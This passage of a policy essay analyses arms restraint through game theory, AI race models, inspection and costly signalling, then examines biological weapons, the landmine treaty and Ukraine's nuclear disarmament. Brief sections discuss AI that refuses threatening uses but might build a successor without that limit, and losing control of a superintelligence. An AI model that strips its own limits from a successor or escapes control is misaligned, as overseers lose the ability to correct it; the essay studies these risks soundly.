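In the third row, the government has a moral objection to building the weapon, which lowers its score by 1.5 in every outcome where it builds. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma back into a Stag Hunt. Restraint now scores at least as well as building if the rival is at least as likely as not to restrain itself. But the government's objection doesn't change the rival's scores. If the rival still values building alone at 5 and has no moral objection, it will build whatever the government does, so *p* is 0. The government will then build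 too, because building scores 0.5 even after the deduction, while restraint scores 0.

The nation would refuse regardless of what its rival did only if the moral cost were above 2. People who think it is inherently wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill presumably hold something like this view, so the chance that the rival shows restraint would not affect their decision.

In the last row, the government finds out early that its rival is building, so it has time to respond and loses less. That halves the confidence it needs. The score for restraining alone was also at issue in a real dispute Jervis describes, over whether the United States should rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe almost certain.

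This complicates the argument for strength, because a state with good intelligence, capable conventional forces and reliable allies loses less if a rival cheats. It can therefore refuse a particular weapon on weaker evidence about the rival. General strength makes restraint less risky, so it would be odd for the best-armed country in the world to claim that any restraint is too risky for it.

Governments do reason this way, though not always completely. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, the two railways would cancel each other out and both countries would have wasted their money. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it didn't mention the possibility that neither country would build.

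### What the numbers leave out

The most serious omission is the loss of the state itself. In the first game, a state that restrains itself alone scores only 2 points less than it would in an arms race, but Jervis says that an exploited state can ultimately lose its sovereignty. If that outcome scores −100 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when the government is 99 percent sure that its rival will also show restraint. This is the argument for military strength in numerical form, and it explains why the argument's defenders are not persuaded by evidence that a rival will *probably* show restraint.

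But the −100 needs justification. It would be reasonable for Melos, and perhaps for a small country beside an expanding empire. It is much harder to justify for a nuclear-armed country that declines to build one type of drone.

The other outcomes in the table can also include disasters. An arms race may end in a war, or in an accident with a weapon that neither side understands. If the outcome in which both sides build is scored 0.5 instead of 2, the threshold in the first game drops from 2/3 to 1/3, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before. Counting a catastrophe in only one box of the table therefore largely decides the answer in advance.

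The example also treats *p* as a fact about the rival, but *p* depends partly on what the state itself says and does. Jervis notes that a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them more likely to desert, which gives him more reason to desert too. Something similar may be happening between Washington and Beijing. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think that both governments recognise the dangers of advanced AI, but that each worries its own restraint would give the other an advantage.

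States also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can break one large bargain into a series of small ones, as Jervis recommends. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before it risks much more. For autonomous weapons, that might mean agreeing first on a few limits that are easy to observe, such as restrictions on where each side stations them. This approach helps only if neither side can gain a decisive lead in a single step.

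### Trading safety for speed

Governments that choose to build military AI must also decide how careful to be, and in a race, taking more care can put them behind. The best-known model of this is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford and at an AI safety institute in California. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will work without disaster. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins.

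Suppose two teams are in a race, each with a skill between 0 and 1, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, each does best by setting its safety at 1/2, which makes the chance of disaster 1/2. With less safety, a team would win more often, but too many of those wins would be disasters.

If both teams know both levels of skill, the team that is behind will cut its precautions whenever that would put it in front, so the leader can keep only as much safety as it has lead. The average lead between two such teams is 1/3, which makes the average chance of disaster 2/3. Knowing the skill levels makes the race more dangerous, because a leader with a close rival knows exactly how little safety it can keep and still stay ahead.

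Hostility between teams also reduces safety. If each team minded the other's victory half as much, the leader could maintain twice as much safety, up to the maximum. Having more teams can also increase the danger.

The model covers only knowledge of how capable a rival is, so its result is no argument against checking whether a rival is keeping to a safety rule. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, which fits a superhuman AI much better than it fits a drone. An army that fields a good autonomous weapon six months late has not usually lost the war. Still, a government that knows its rival is about to deploy such a weapon has an obvious temptation to shorten its own testing, and the people harmed as a result may be civilians in a third country.

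### Why inspection can be dangerous

Early detection makes restraint safer, but states seldom agree to inspect one another. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but an inspector who sees that much may also learn how to attack the state. If no level of access can show compliance without exposing the state to attack, two states can both want a limit and still be unable to agree on one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

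Iraq is the clearest of the three. For years, Saddam Hussein obstructed the United Nations inspectors searching for banned weapons. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of his security services' buildings, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on those services. Saddam had hidden weapons programmes in the early 1990s, but he would have had a reason to keep inspectors out even if he had hidden nothing.

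Software makes the problem harder. A country can count another's missile silos by satellite without learning how the missiles steer. But an inspector checking whether a drone waits for a person to choose the target would have to examine its software, which would also reveal what the drone looks for and perhaps how to hide from it. Building a missile also takes months and leaves a factory as evidence, whereas an army could show an inspector one version of its software and load another the next day. And if the drone relies on a trained model, even its makers may not be able to tell from the code what it will do in a new situation.

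Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted as planes and missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. That disagreement is itself dangerous, because both could enter a war expecting to win.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a more hopeful view of inspection, though for a different technology. It argues that a state project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would stand out from civilian AI and be largely separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspection has historically worked under those conditions. This is plausible while the project needs enormous data centres. Autonomous weapons are neither distinct from civilian technology nor separate from the economy, since the software that lets a drone follow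 a tank is close to the software that lets one follow and film a cyclist. It may be easier to check that a country is not building a superintelligence than to check that its drones follow their operators' commands.

Inspectors might therefore do better to check what they can see, such as the number and range of the aircraft, where they are based and how long they can stay in the air. Limits on these would restrict the damage if nobody was choosing the targets, though they would not prove that a person chose each one. Even a perfect inspection, as Jervis says, cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later, but it can give warning. Without inspection, one state may keep a promise for decades while another breaks it, as the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons.

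### How a strong state might prove its restraint

A state that has decided to hold back still has to convince its rivals that it will. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could do this if it seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI. They use "restraint" narrowly to mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make this easy. The United States could still build that AI and would only have to limit its use, which is a much weaker demand than giving up the weapon.

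One approach is to send costly signals, which are actions expensive enough to be more credible than words. Patell and Guest sort them by when the state bears the cost and whether it can avoid it. A public promise costs nothing to keep, but a government that breaks it damages its reputation. Other signals impose a cost whatever the state does, either at once or in instalments. With the last kind, the state bears the cost first and recovers it by keeping its word. For example, it might house a large share of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the state attacked anyone.

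Sacrifices that a state makes regardless of what it does later are nearly useless for reassuring a rival. They don't change what the state will want to do once it is dominant. An aggressive state would also make them willingly, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from getting through the dangerous period without being attacked. A public promise has a related weakness, because both kinds of state would make it. It can reassure a rival only if breaking it would harm the state more than dominance would benefit it, so that even an aggressive government would rather keep it.

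Two further problems make that demanding condition even harder to meet. First, power may shift. A sum that looks huge today could be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer, and a country that no longer needs allies may not care what they think of it. The chips abroad have the same weakness, since a state strong enough to crush its rivals might be strong enough to take them back.

The second is that intentions may shift. Leaders leave office, and a leader who stays may want more once they can get it. This seems especially awkward for democracies, whose voters can replace a cautious president with a reckless one every few years. But democracies have institutions that outlast a president, and Patell and Guest suggest using them. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike and could tighten the rules that let presidents keep covert operations from most of its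 members. If this worked, some of the checks that make a state good at home would also give other countries less reason to fear it.

More drastically, the United States could try to remove the option altogether by building AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or that refuses to use them even when its operator asks. Patell and Guest admit that nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, that rivals would struggle to confirm the limit, and that such a system might help design a successor without it.

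They also consider the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These would move the world towards the safer half of Jervis's scheme, where outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. But they would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since a few such weapons among thousands of ordinary ones would hardly reassure a rival. They would also have to be very hard to fool. A government that wanted to strike first could fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and an enemy could try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. A weapon that shuts down outside a fixed area would be simpler, because it needs to detect only its own location.

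None of this would satisfy a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. Patell and Guest reply that a real rival would be unsure of both, so even partial reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking. This is probably right, but reassurance can also backfire. They warn that if the Pentagon rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons as a gesture of restraint, rivals might suspect that it had a new capability to restrain.

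### Does superiority provoke an attack or deter one?

A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, launched when the rival is not about to strike. Jervis quotes the German chancellor Bismarck, who called preventive war suicide from fear of death. But Bismarck also said that no government that thought war was inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose when it started.

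Katzke and Futerman use this to argue against those who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China and Russia know it too, and they have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. They would hold back only if they didn't see the project's importance, didn't know it existed, or expected to win the race themselves. They could expect to win only if the race were close, in which case the United States could lose.

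*The Manhattan Trap* (2024) adds the dangers that the winner loses control of its AI and that whoever controls it becomes too powerful for democracy to survive. The paper concludes that the race is a Stag Hunt, in which every state would prefer that nobody raced. In the worked example, this makes building alone worth 3. An American official who thinks the United States could win safely and remain a democracy would put it at 5. Most of the disagreement about racing is over the value of building alone, for which nobody has good evidence.

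There are also reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and that strikes on data centres might fail to stop it. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where China and the United States could end up fighting anyway.

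The record of attacks on nuclear programmes mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered striking China's programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. During the four years when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union built its own and did not attack, though it had few means of doing so.

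Supporters of racing reply that a large enough lead would prevent war, because no rival would dare to start one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in 2024. He also argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model in "Racing to the Precipice" partly supports this argument, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing the race.

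Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a war and that it would then use its lead to improve safety. The first assumption seems weaker. Superiority can deter a rival once the rival believes it exists, but the rival has the most reason to attack shortly before that, when it can see the lead and could still destroy it. A country that announces its intention to become unbeatable therefore warns its rivals that they have limited time to attack.

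Much less is at stake with the weapons that armies are building now. A fleet of drones that choose their own targets would not threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed rival, so China and Russia seem very unlikely to start a war to stop one. They would be far more likely to build their own.

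## Two weapons given up: biological weapons and landmines

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, which use germs or their toxins to cause disease, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them but secretly expanded its own programme. The case is an unusually direct test of unilateral restraint because the rival cheated.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

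The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By the late 1960s Congress was questioning this work critically, partly because an army test of nerve gas in Utah in 1968 had apparently killed thousands of sheep. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, and President Richard Nixon ordered one in May 1969. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents), Nixon said there had been no such review in over 15 years, which had left the government's objectives unclear.

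The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to make biological weapons, but Nixon's scientific advisers wanted to end the programme and doubted the weapons had much military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an attack in progress. Wind and sunlight affect how far they travel and how long they survive, and an epidemic could reach the army that started it.

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort were coming to fruition. Trials in the Pacific had suggested that a single aircraft could infect a very large area. But the United States could already destroy large areas with nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little. When the speechwriter William Safire asked about keeping a few for retaliation, Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

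The success of the trials gave the United States a reason to stop developing biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that these weapons could give many countries a cheap way to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons. Countries that already had nuclear weapons, like the United States, had the most to lose if a cheap substitute spread, and American research would show others how to make one.

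On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a top-secret order issued the same day, still allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. Nixon also kept chemical weapons for retaliation. In February 1970 he renounced toxins as well.

He had therefore given up a weapon his advisers thought he could do without, and relied instead on one that could kill more people. Giving up the first was still worthwhile, but the decision gives us little evidence about whether a state can safely refuse a weapon its army badly needs.

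### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already ended its own biological weapons programme, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress (Leitenberg, 2014). The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

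The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons. The United States had destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, so the treaty required it to give up almost nothing more.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The programme had existed since 1928, when no other country had one. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history, puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000. They worked in 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Seven or eight of the plants were ready to make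 germs if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them.

Western governments learned most of this from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to end it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visitors, but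 talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors.

There is much better evidence of the Soviet programme's size than of its purpose. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, explains that most of the evidence comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or later talked, and that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know the reasons for leaders' decisions. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 cover only 1986 to 1992, long after the decision to expand.

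### Why the Soviet Union expanded as America stopped

Zilinskas traces much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo on science. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West after the state spent decades backing the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressing genetics. He wanted money for genetic engineering, and he got it by promising weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential promoter.

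If this account is right, the American renunciation had almost no effect on the Soviet decision. Ovchinnikov could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use the new genetics for weapons, and the Soviet General Staff, which had the final say, thought the United States was ahead in most areas that mattered. This is a problem for anyone who hopes restraint will set an example, because a rival may arm for reasons that have more to do with its own scientists and generals than with what the other side does.

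The United States also undermined its own announcement. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House found out only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have led the Soviets to expand their production of anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since a government already determined to cheat might do so on a larger scale if it thought its rival was cheating too.

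Some Soviet scientists thought the American renunciation of biological weapons was a sham. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that he had believed this, despite twenty years of American statements to the contrary, until he toured the old American sites in December 1991.

### What the cheating cost

The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with germs, and it would have struggled to do so. Leitenberg says that its bombers, which carried spray tanks or small bombs, could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence for the reports of germ warheads on intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were in Europe and China, so the risks of the American decision to give up biological weapons fell largely on America's allies.

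The programme's only known mass deaths were of Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

The United States might also have been worse off if it had carried on, because a bigger American programme would have given the Soviets more to copy. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. The Pentagon had even published technical details of its germ bomblets, which the Soviets apparently copied.

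The best argument that the United States lost something by giving up biological weapons concerns retaliation. If a strange epidemic had broken out among NATO troops in 1985, an American president would have had to choose between a nuclear response, which might have seemed wildly excessive, and a much weaker one. Biological weapons would have allowed a response in between. But the United States would have gained very little from keeping them, because the president would still have had to establish that the epidemic was an attack, and such slow weapons would have been a poor way to stop an advancing army.

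That judgement depends on how a war that never happened would have gone. It also depends on the American nuclear arsenal, so the case shows only that unilateral restraint can be safe for a state that is strong in other ways. A country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would have had less reason to feel safe if it had discovered a programme like Biopreparat in a neighbouring country.

### The ban on landmines

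An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it. Nobody chooses the victim, so the mine resembles a crude autonomous weapon. It can still kill decades after a war ends.

In 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back to Ottawa within about a year and sign a complete ban. This bypassed slower talks in Geneva, where any country could block an agreement. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997. The Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and requires them to clear the mines already on their land. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

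The strongest military powers mostly did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. An AFP report published by Boursorama, *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among 35 countries that have not joined. American governments said they needed mines to defend South Korea. Even so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States behaved almost like a member for years. It used the mines only in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and paid more than any other country to remove them. In 2024 it broke its own rule against exports by sending some to Ukraine. The Association now counts the Trump administration's landmine policy among the setbacks to the ban.

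The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines between them, and 32 have cleared all the known minefields on their territory. These figures come from the latest Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The Monitor recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and only about 3,500 in 2013. Some of that fall came from the end of wars in places such as Angola, though clearance and the drop in production surely helped. Casualties have since risen. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* gives 7,093 for 2020, about 4,700 for 2022 and, after three years of increases, 6,929 for 2025.

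Just over half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were refugees returning to land mined during the war. The recent increase in casualties is therefore weak evidence against the treaty in countries that have obeyed it, but it shows how much harm the ban does not prevent.

### Five countries leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that the military threat from Russia had grown and that they had to consider every way of strengthening their defences, according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country notifies the United Nations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became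 the first countries to leave the treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

The speaker of Lithuania's parliament, Saulius Skvernelis, pointed out that the enemy in Ukraine was not bound by any conventions. This was just as true when Lithuania joined the landmine treaty, because Russia never signed it, but a Russian invasion had since become more likely. Finland and Poland both joined in 2012, when a land war with Russia seemed remote, and each then destroyed about a million mines. They accepted a limit that Russia rejected, and kept to it while the risk seemed low.

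The five have different aims in leaving. Estonia's defence minister said his country had no plans to use mines for now, so it was mainly regaining the option. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland, by contrast, intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and that its officials have talked of exporting them to allies. The purchase would equal more than a quarter of all the mines treaty members have destroyed since the 1990s. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028, about as many as it destroyed.

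The military argument for mines is that they slow an invader cheaply, which matters to a small country waiting for its allies. Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, help, but infantry can clear them by hand unless something, such as anti-personnel mines, makes that dangerous. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against landmines, doubts that the new mines will be much use. She thinks governments want to show voters that they are doing something, and asks how mines could protect anyone from drones. This objection seems weak, since an army still needs soldiers to hold territory, and mines are meant to stop soldiers. Her suggestion that governments would do more good by spending the money on advanced equipment is stronger, but settling it would take a detailed comparison of costs.

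The moral objection is that the mines will kill civilians, as Overton (2026) warns in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*. The five governments have promised to protect civilians, and a fenced and mapped minefield on a country's own border is far less dangerous than mines that militias have scattered around villages. But a map is useful only while the mines stay where the army put them. An army that is losing ground may lay mines in a hurry, and drones can now drop them. The people at risk would then include the defenders' own citizens when they return to that land.

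The campaign also worries that when democracies abandon under pressure a norm they helped to make, other governments can more easily say that their own situation is exceptional too. The number of countries outside the treaty that make anti-personnel mines, or keep the option open, rose from 12 in ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) to 15 a year later. Some of that increase comes from the departing states themselves.

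### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

Ukraine was breaking the treaty even before Russia's full-scale invasion, because it had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile. On 18 July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty while the war lasted. It chose suspension over withdrawal because, under the treaty, a country that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out remains a member until the war ends.

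Human Rights Watch says that members cannot lawfully suspend the treaty, least of all in wartime, and that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new mines in violation of it. The Swiss government reached a similar view of the suspension in October 2025 and decided to object formally, according to the Counter-IED Report. *States Parties Affirm*, from the charity Norwegian People's Aid, reports that the member states jointly affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension.

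The legal case against Ukraine looks very strong. The treaty forbids mines under any circumstances, and its drafters added the wartime rule so that a country could not drop the ban when fighting made it inconvenient. Ukraine also cannot claim that Russia broke the agreement first, because Russia never joined.

The moral case is less clear. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a scale not seen for decades, and Switzerland can condemn the suspension without having to hold a front line. If Ukraine's mines kept Russian forces out of its towns, they might spare more civilians than they harmed. But almost a quarter of Ukraine may already be contaminated with mines and unexploded ordnance, and every new minefield adds to what Ukrainians will have to clear.

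### When the limits held

Whether a government gives up a weapon for good depends a lot on how useful it thinks the weapon is. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to the American arsenal, and the United States has kept to its renunciation for more than half a century. The governments on Russia's border believe, perhaps mistakenly, that landmines would help them, and most of them dropped the ban within four years of the invasion of Ukraine. Soviet officials valued biological weapons enough to risk getting caught breaking a treaty they had just signed.

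Countries facing a nearby threat find it harder to keep a limit on weapons, but some still do. Norway, like Finland, borders Russia, yet it has stayed in the landmine treaty. Mines would help Norway less than Finland because Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict. It already has many minefields from earlier wars, and more mines would do little against the air strikes it has suffered.

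It also matters what other means of defence a country has and who controls them. In 1969 the United States could answer any attack with its own nuclear weapons. The five departing countries belong to NATO, but their allies would need time to send troops, and a small country could be under occupation in the meantime. Machiavelli's warning about relying on other people's soldiers applies to these five. Ukraine, the only one of these countries that broke the law, had no ally bound by treaty to fight for it.

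Military strength does not guarantee restraint. Russia and China have huge conventional armies and nuclear weapons, but neither has ever accepted the landmine ban. The United States has not accepted it either, though it could defend itself without anti-personnel mines more easily than almost any country that gave them up.

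## Ukraine, from disarmament to self-guiding drones

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many people now cite Ukraine as proof that a country should never give up a weapon its enemy still has.

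### Who could launch the missiles

*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 smaller battlefield weapons on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine could not fire the missiles. An official American history, which the Cato Institute quotes, says nobody denied that the authority to launch remained in Moscow.

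Formally, the leaders of the four former Soviet republics with nuclear weapons had to agree on any launch, over a special telephone line. According to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least a veto, but he got an exchange of codes with the general who commanded the missiles. This would have worked only if the general chose to consult him after receiving orders from Moscow.

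Ukraine could probably have taken control of the weapons within 6 to 18 months, according to estimates from the period. Not all of them would have been useful. Ukraine had built the newer missiles, the SS-24s, but they could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so they could not threaten European Russia. The older SS-19s could reach Moscow, but they ran on toxic fuel and would wear out by 1998. The bombers had the weakest safeguards against unauthorised use. Ukraine also had no plant for enriching uranium or making warheads, and its space agency estimated that building these and a new guidance system would cost $3 billion. Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons with less to start from.

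Ukraine therefore gave up the chance to build a deterrent, which was a smaller loss than giving up a working one but a larger loss than handing back another country's missiles.

### Why Ukraine gave them up

Ukraine first promised to be free of nuclear weapons in July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and the missiles tied the country to Moscow's chain of command. Volodymyr Vassylenko, who wrote the promise, thought a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent. He wanted to give up the weapons to escape a stronger state's control, which reverses the usual argument for military strength.

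Russian behaviour soon made some Ukrainians less willing to disarm. According to *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993), the men who staged a coup in Moscow in August 1991 sent a general to Kyiv to threaten that the army would move in. In May 1992 the Russian parliament declared the Soviet Union's 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal. Ukraine began to ask for money and security guarantees in return for the warheads.

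In February 1993 Ukraine's foreign ministry weighed the options in *Possible consequences of alternative approaches to implementation of Ukraine's nuclear policy* (1993). It thought nuclear weapons would give Ukraine some security and a much stronger position in negotiations. But it expected sanctions, perhaps a blockade, and an end to Russian fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. It also thought the country's cities would become targets, and that another country might misread Ukraine's intentions and attack first. The ministry considered keeping some missiles without nuclear warheads, but thought they would cost more than they were worth and would still be targets.

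Under a January 1994 deal, Ukraine received compensation for the uranium in its warheads. On 5 December it signed the Budapest Memorandum with the United States, Britain and Russia. The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that American officials preferred "assurances" to a binding guarantee because they wanted to be free to answer a Russian attack with sanctions or military aid. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories would take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The treaty against biological weapons has the same flaw, because complaints under it also go to the Security Council.

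### Mearsheimer against Miller

In the summer of 1993, *Foreign Affairs* published two articles on whether Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, the Chicago political scientist Mearsheimer (1993) argued that it should. He expected relations with Russia to worsen, and named Crimea and Ukraine's large Russian minority as possible causes of a crisis. In his view, Russia was about three times as powerful, so a Ukrainian army would fight hard but eventually lose, and no Western country would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee. That left nuclear weapons as the only deterrent, and he thought Ukraine would keep them whatever other countries wanted.

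He also thought nuclear weapons would put less strain on Ukrainian society than a conventional army big enough to face Russia. Such an army would need far more money and men, and leaders would have to whip up nationalism to get them. Friedberg describes a similar trade-off in Cold War America.

Mearsheimer's critics worried that Russia would attack before the Ukrainian arsenal was ready. He calculated that if a surprise attack destroyed all the bombers and 90 percent of the missiles, Ukraine would still have 18 missiles with 128 warheads, and that just 13 of those warheads would devastate Russia if they reached its cities. But Ukraine couldn't yet launch any of the 18 missiles, and five of them were SS-24s, which could not reach the cities of European Russia. Mearsheimer answered that Russia could never be sure Ukraine had nothing to fire back. That doubt might well have deterred a cautious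 government, but Ukraine's survival would have depended on Russian caution for a year or more.

Steven Miller, a security scholar at Harvard, took the other side in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993). He granted that the case for keeping the weapons was not easy to dismiss, but doubted that they would make the region more stable or Ukraine safer, given the dangers of the transition and the damage to relations with Russia and the West.

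Ukraine's parliament ratified disarmament even though its members clearly preferred Mearsheimer's article to Miller's. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, after an organisation gave them both articles in translation, they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

### What the invasions prove

Mearsheimer correctly predicted where trouble would start and that the West would be reluctant to promise to fight, but he was wrong that Ukraine would inevitably keep its nuclear weapons. He may also have underrated Ukraine's army, which drove Russian forces back from Kyiv in 2022 with the help of Western arms. In *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (November 2025), Chyba calls the invasion a failure of deterrence but notes that Ukraine remains unconquered.

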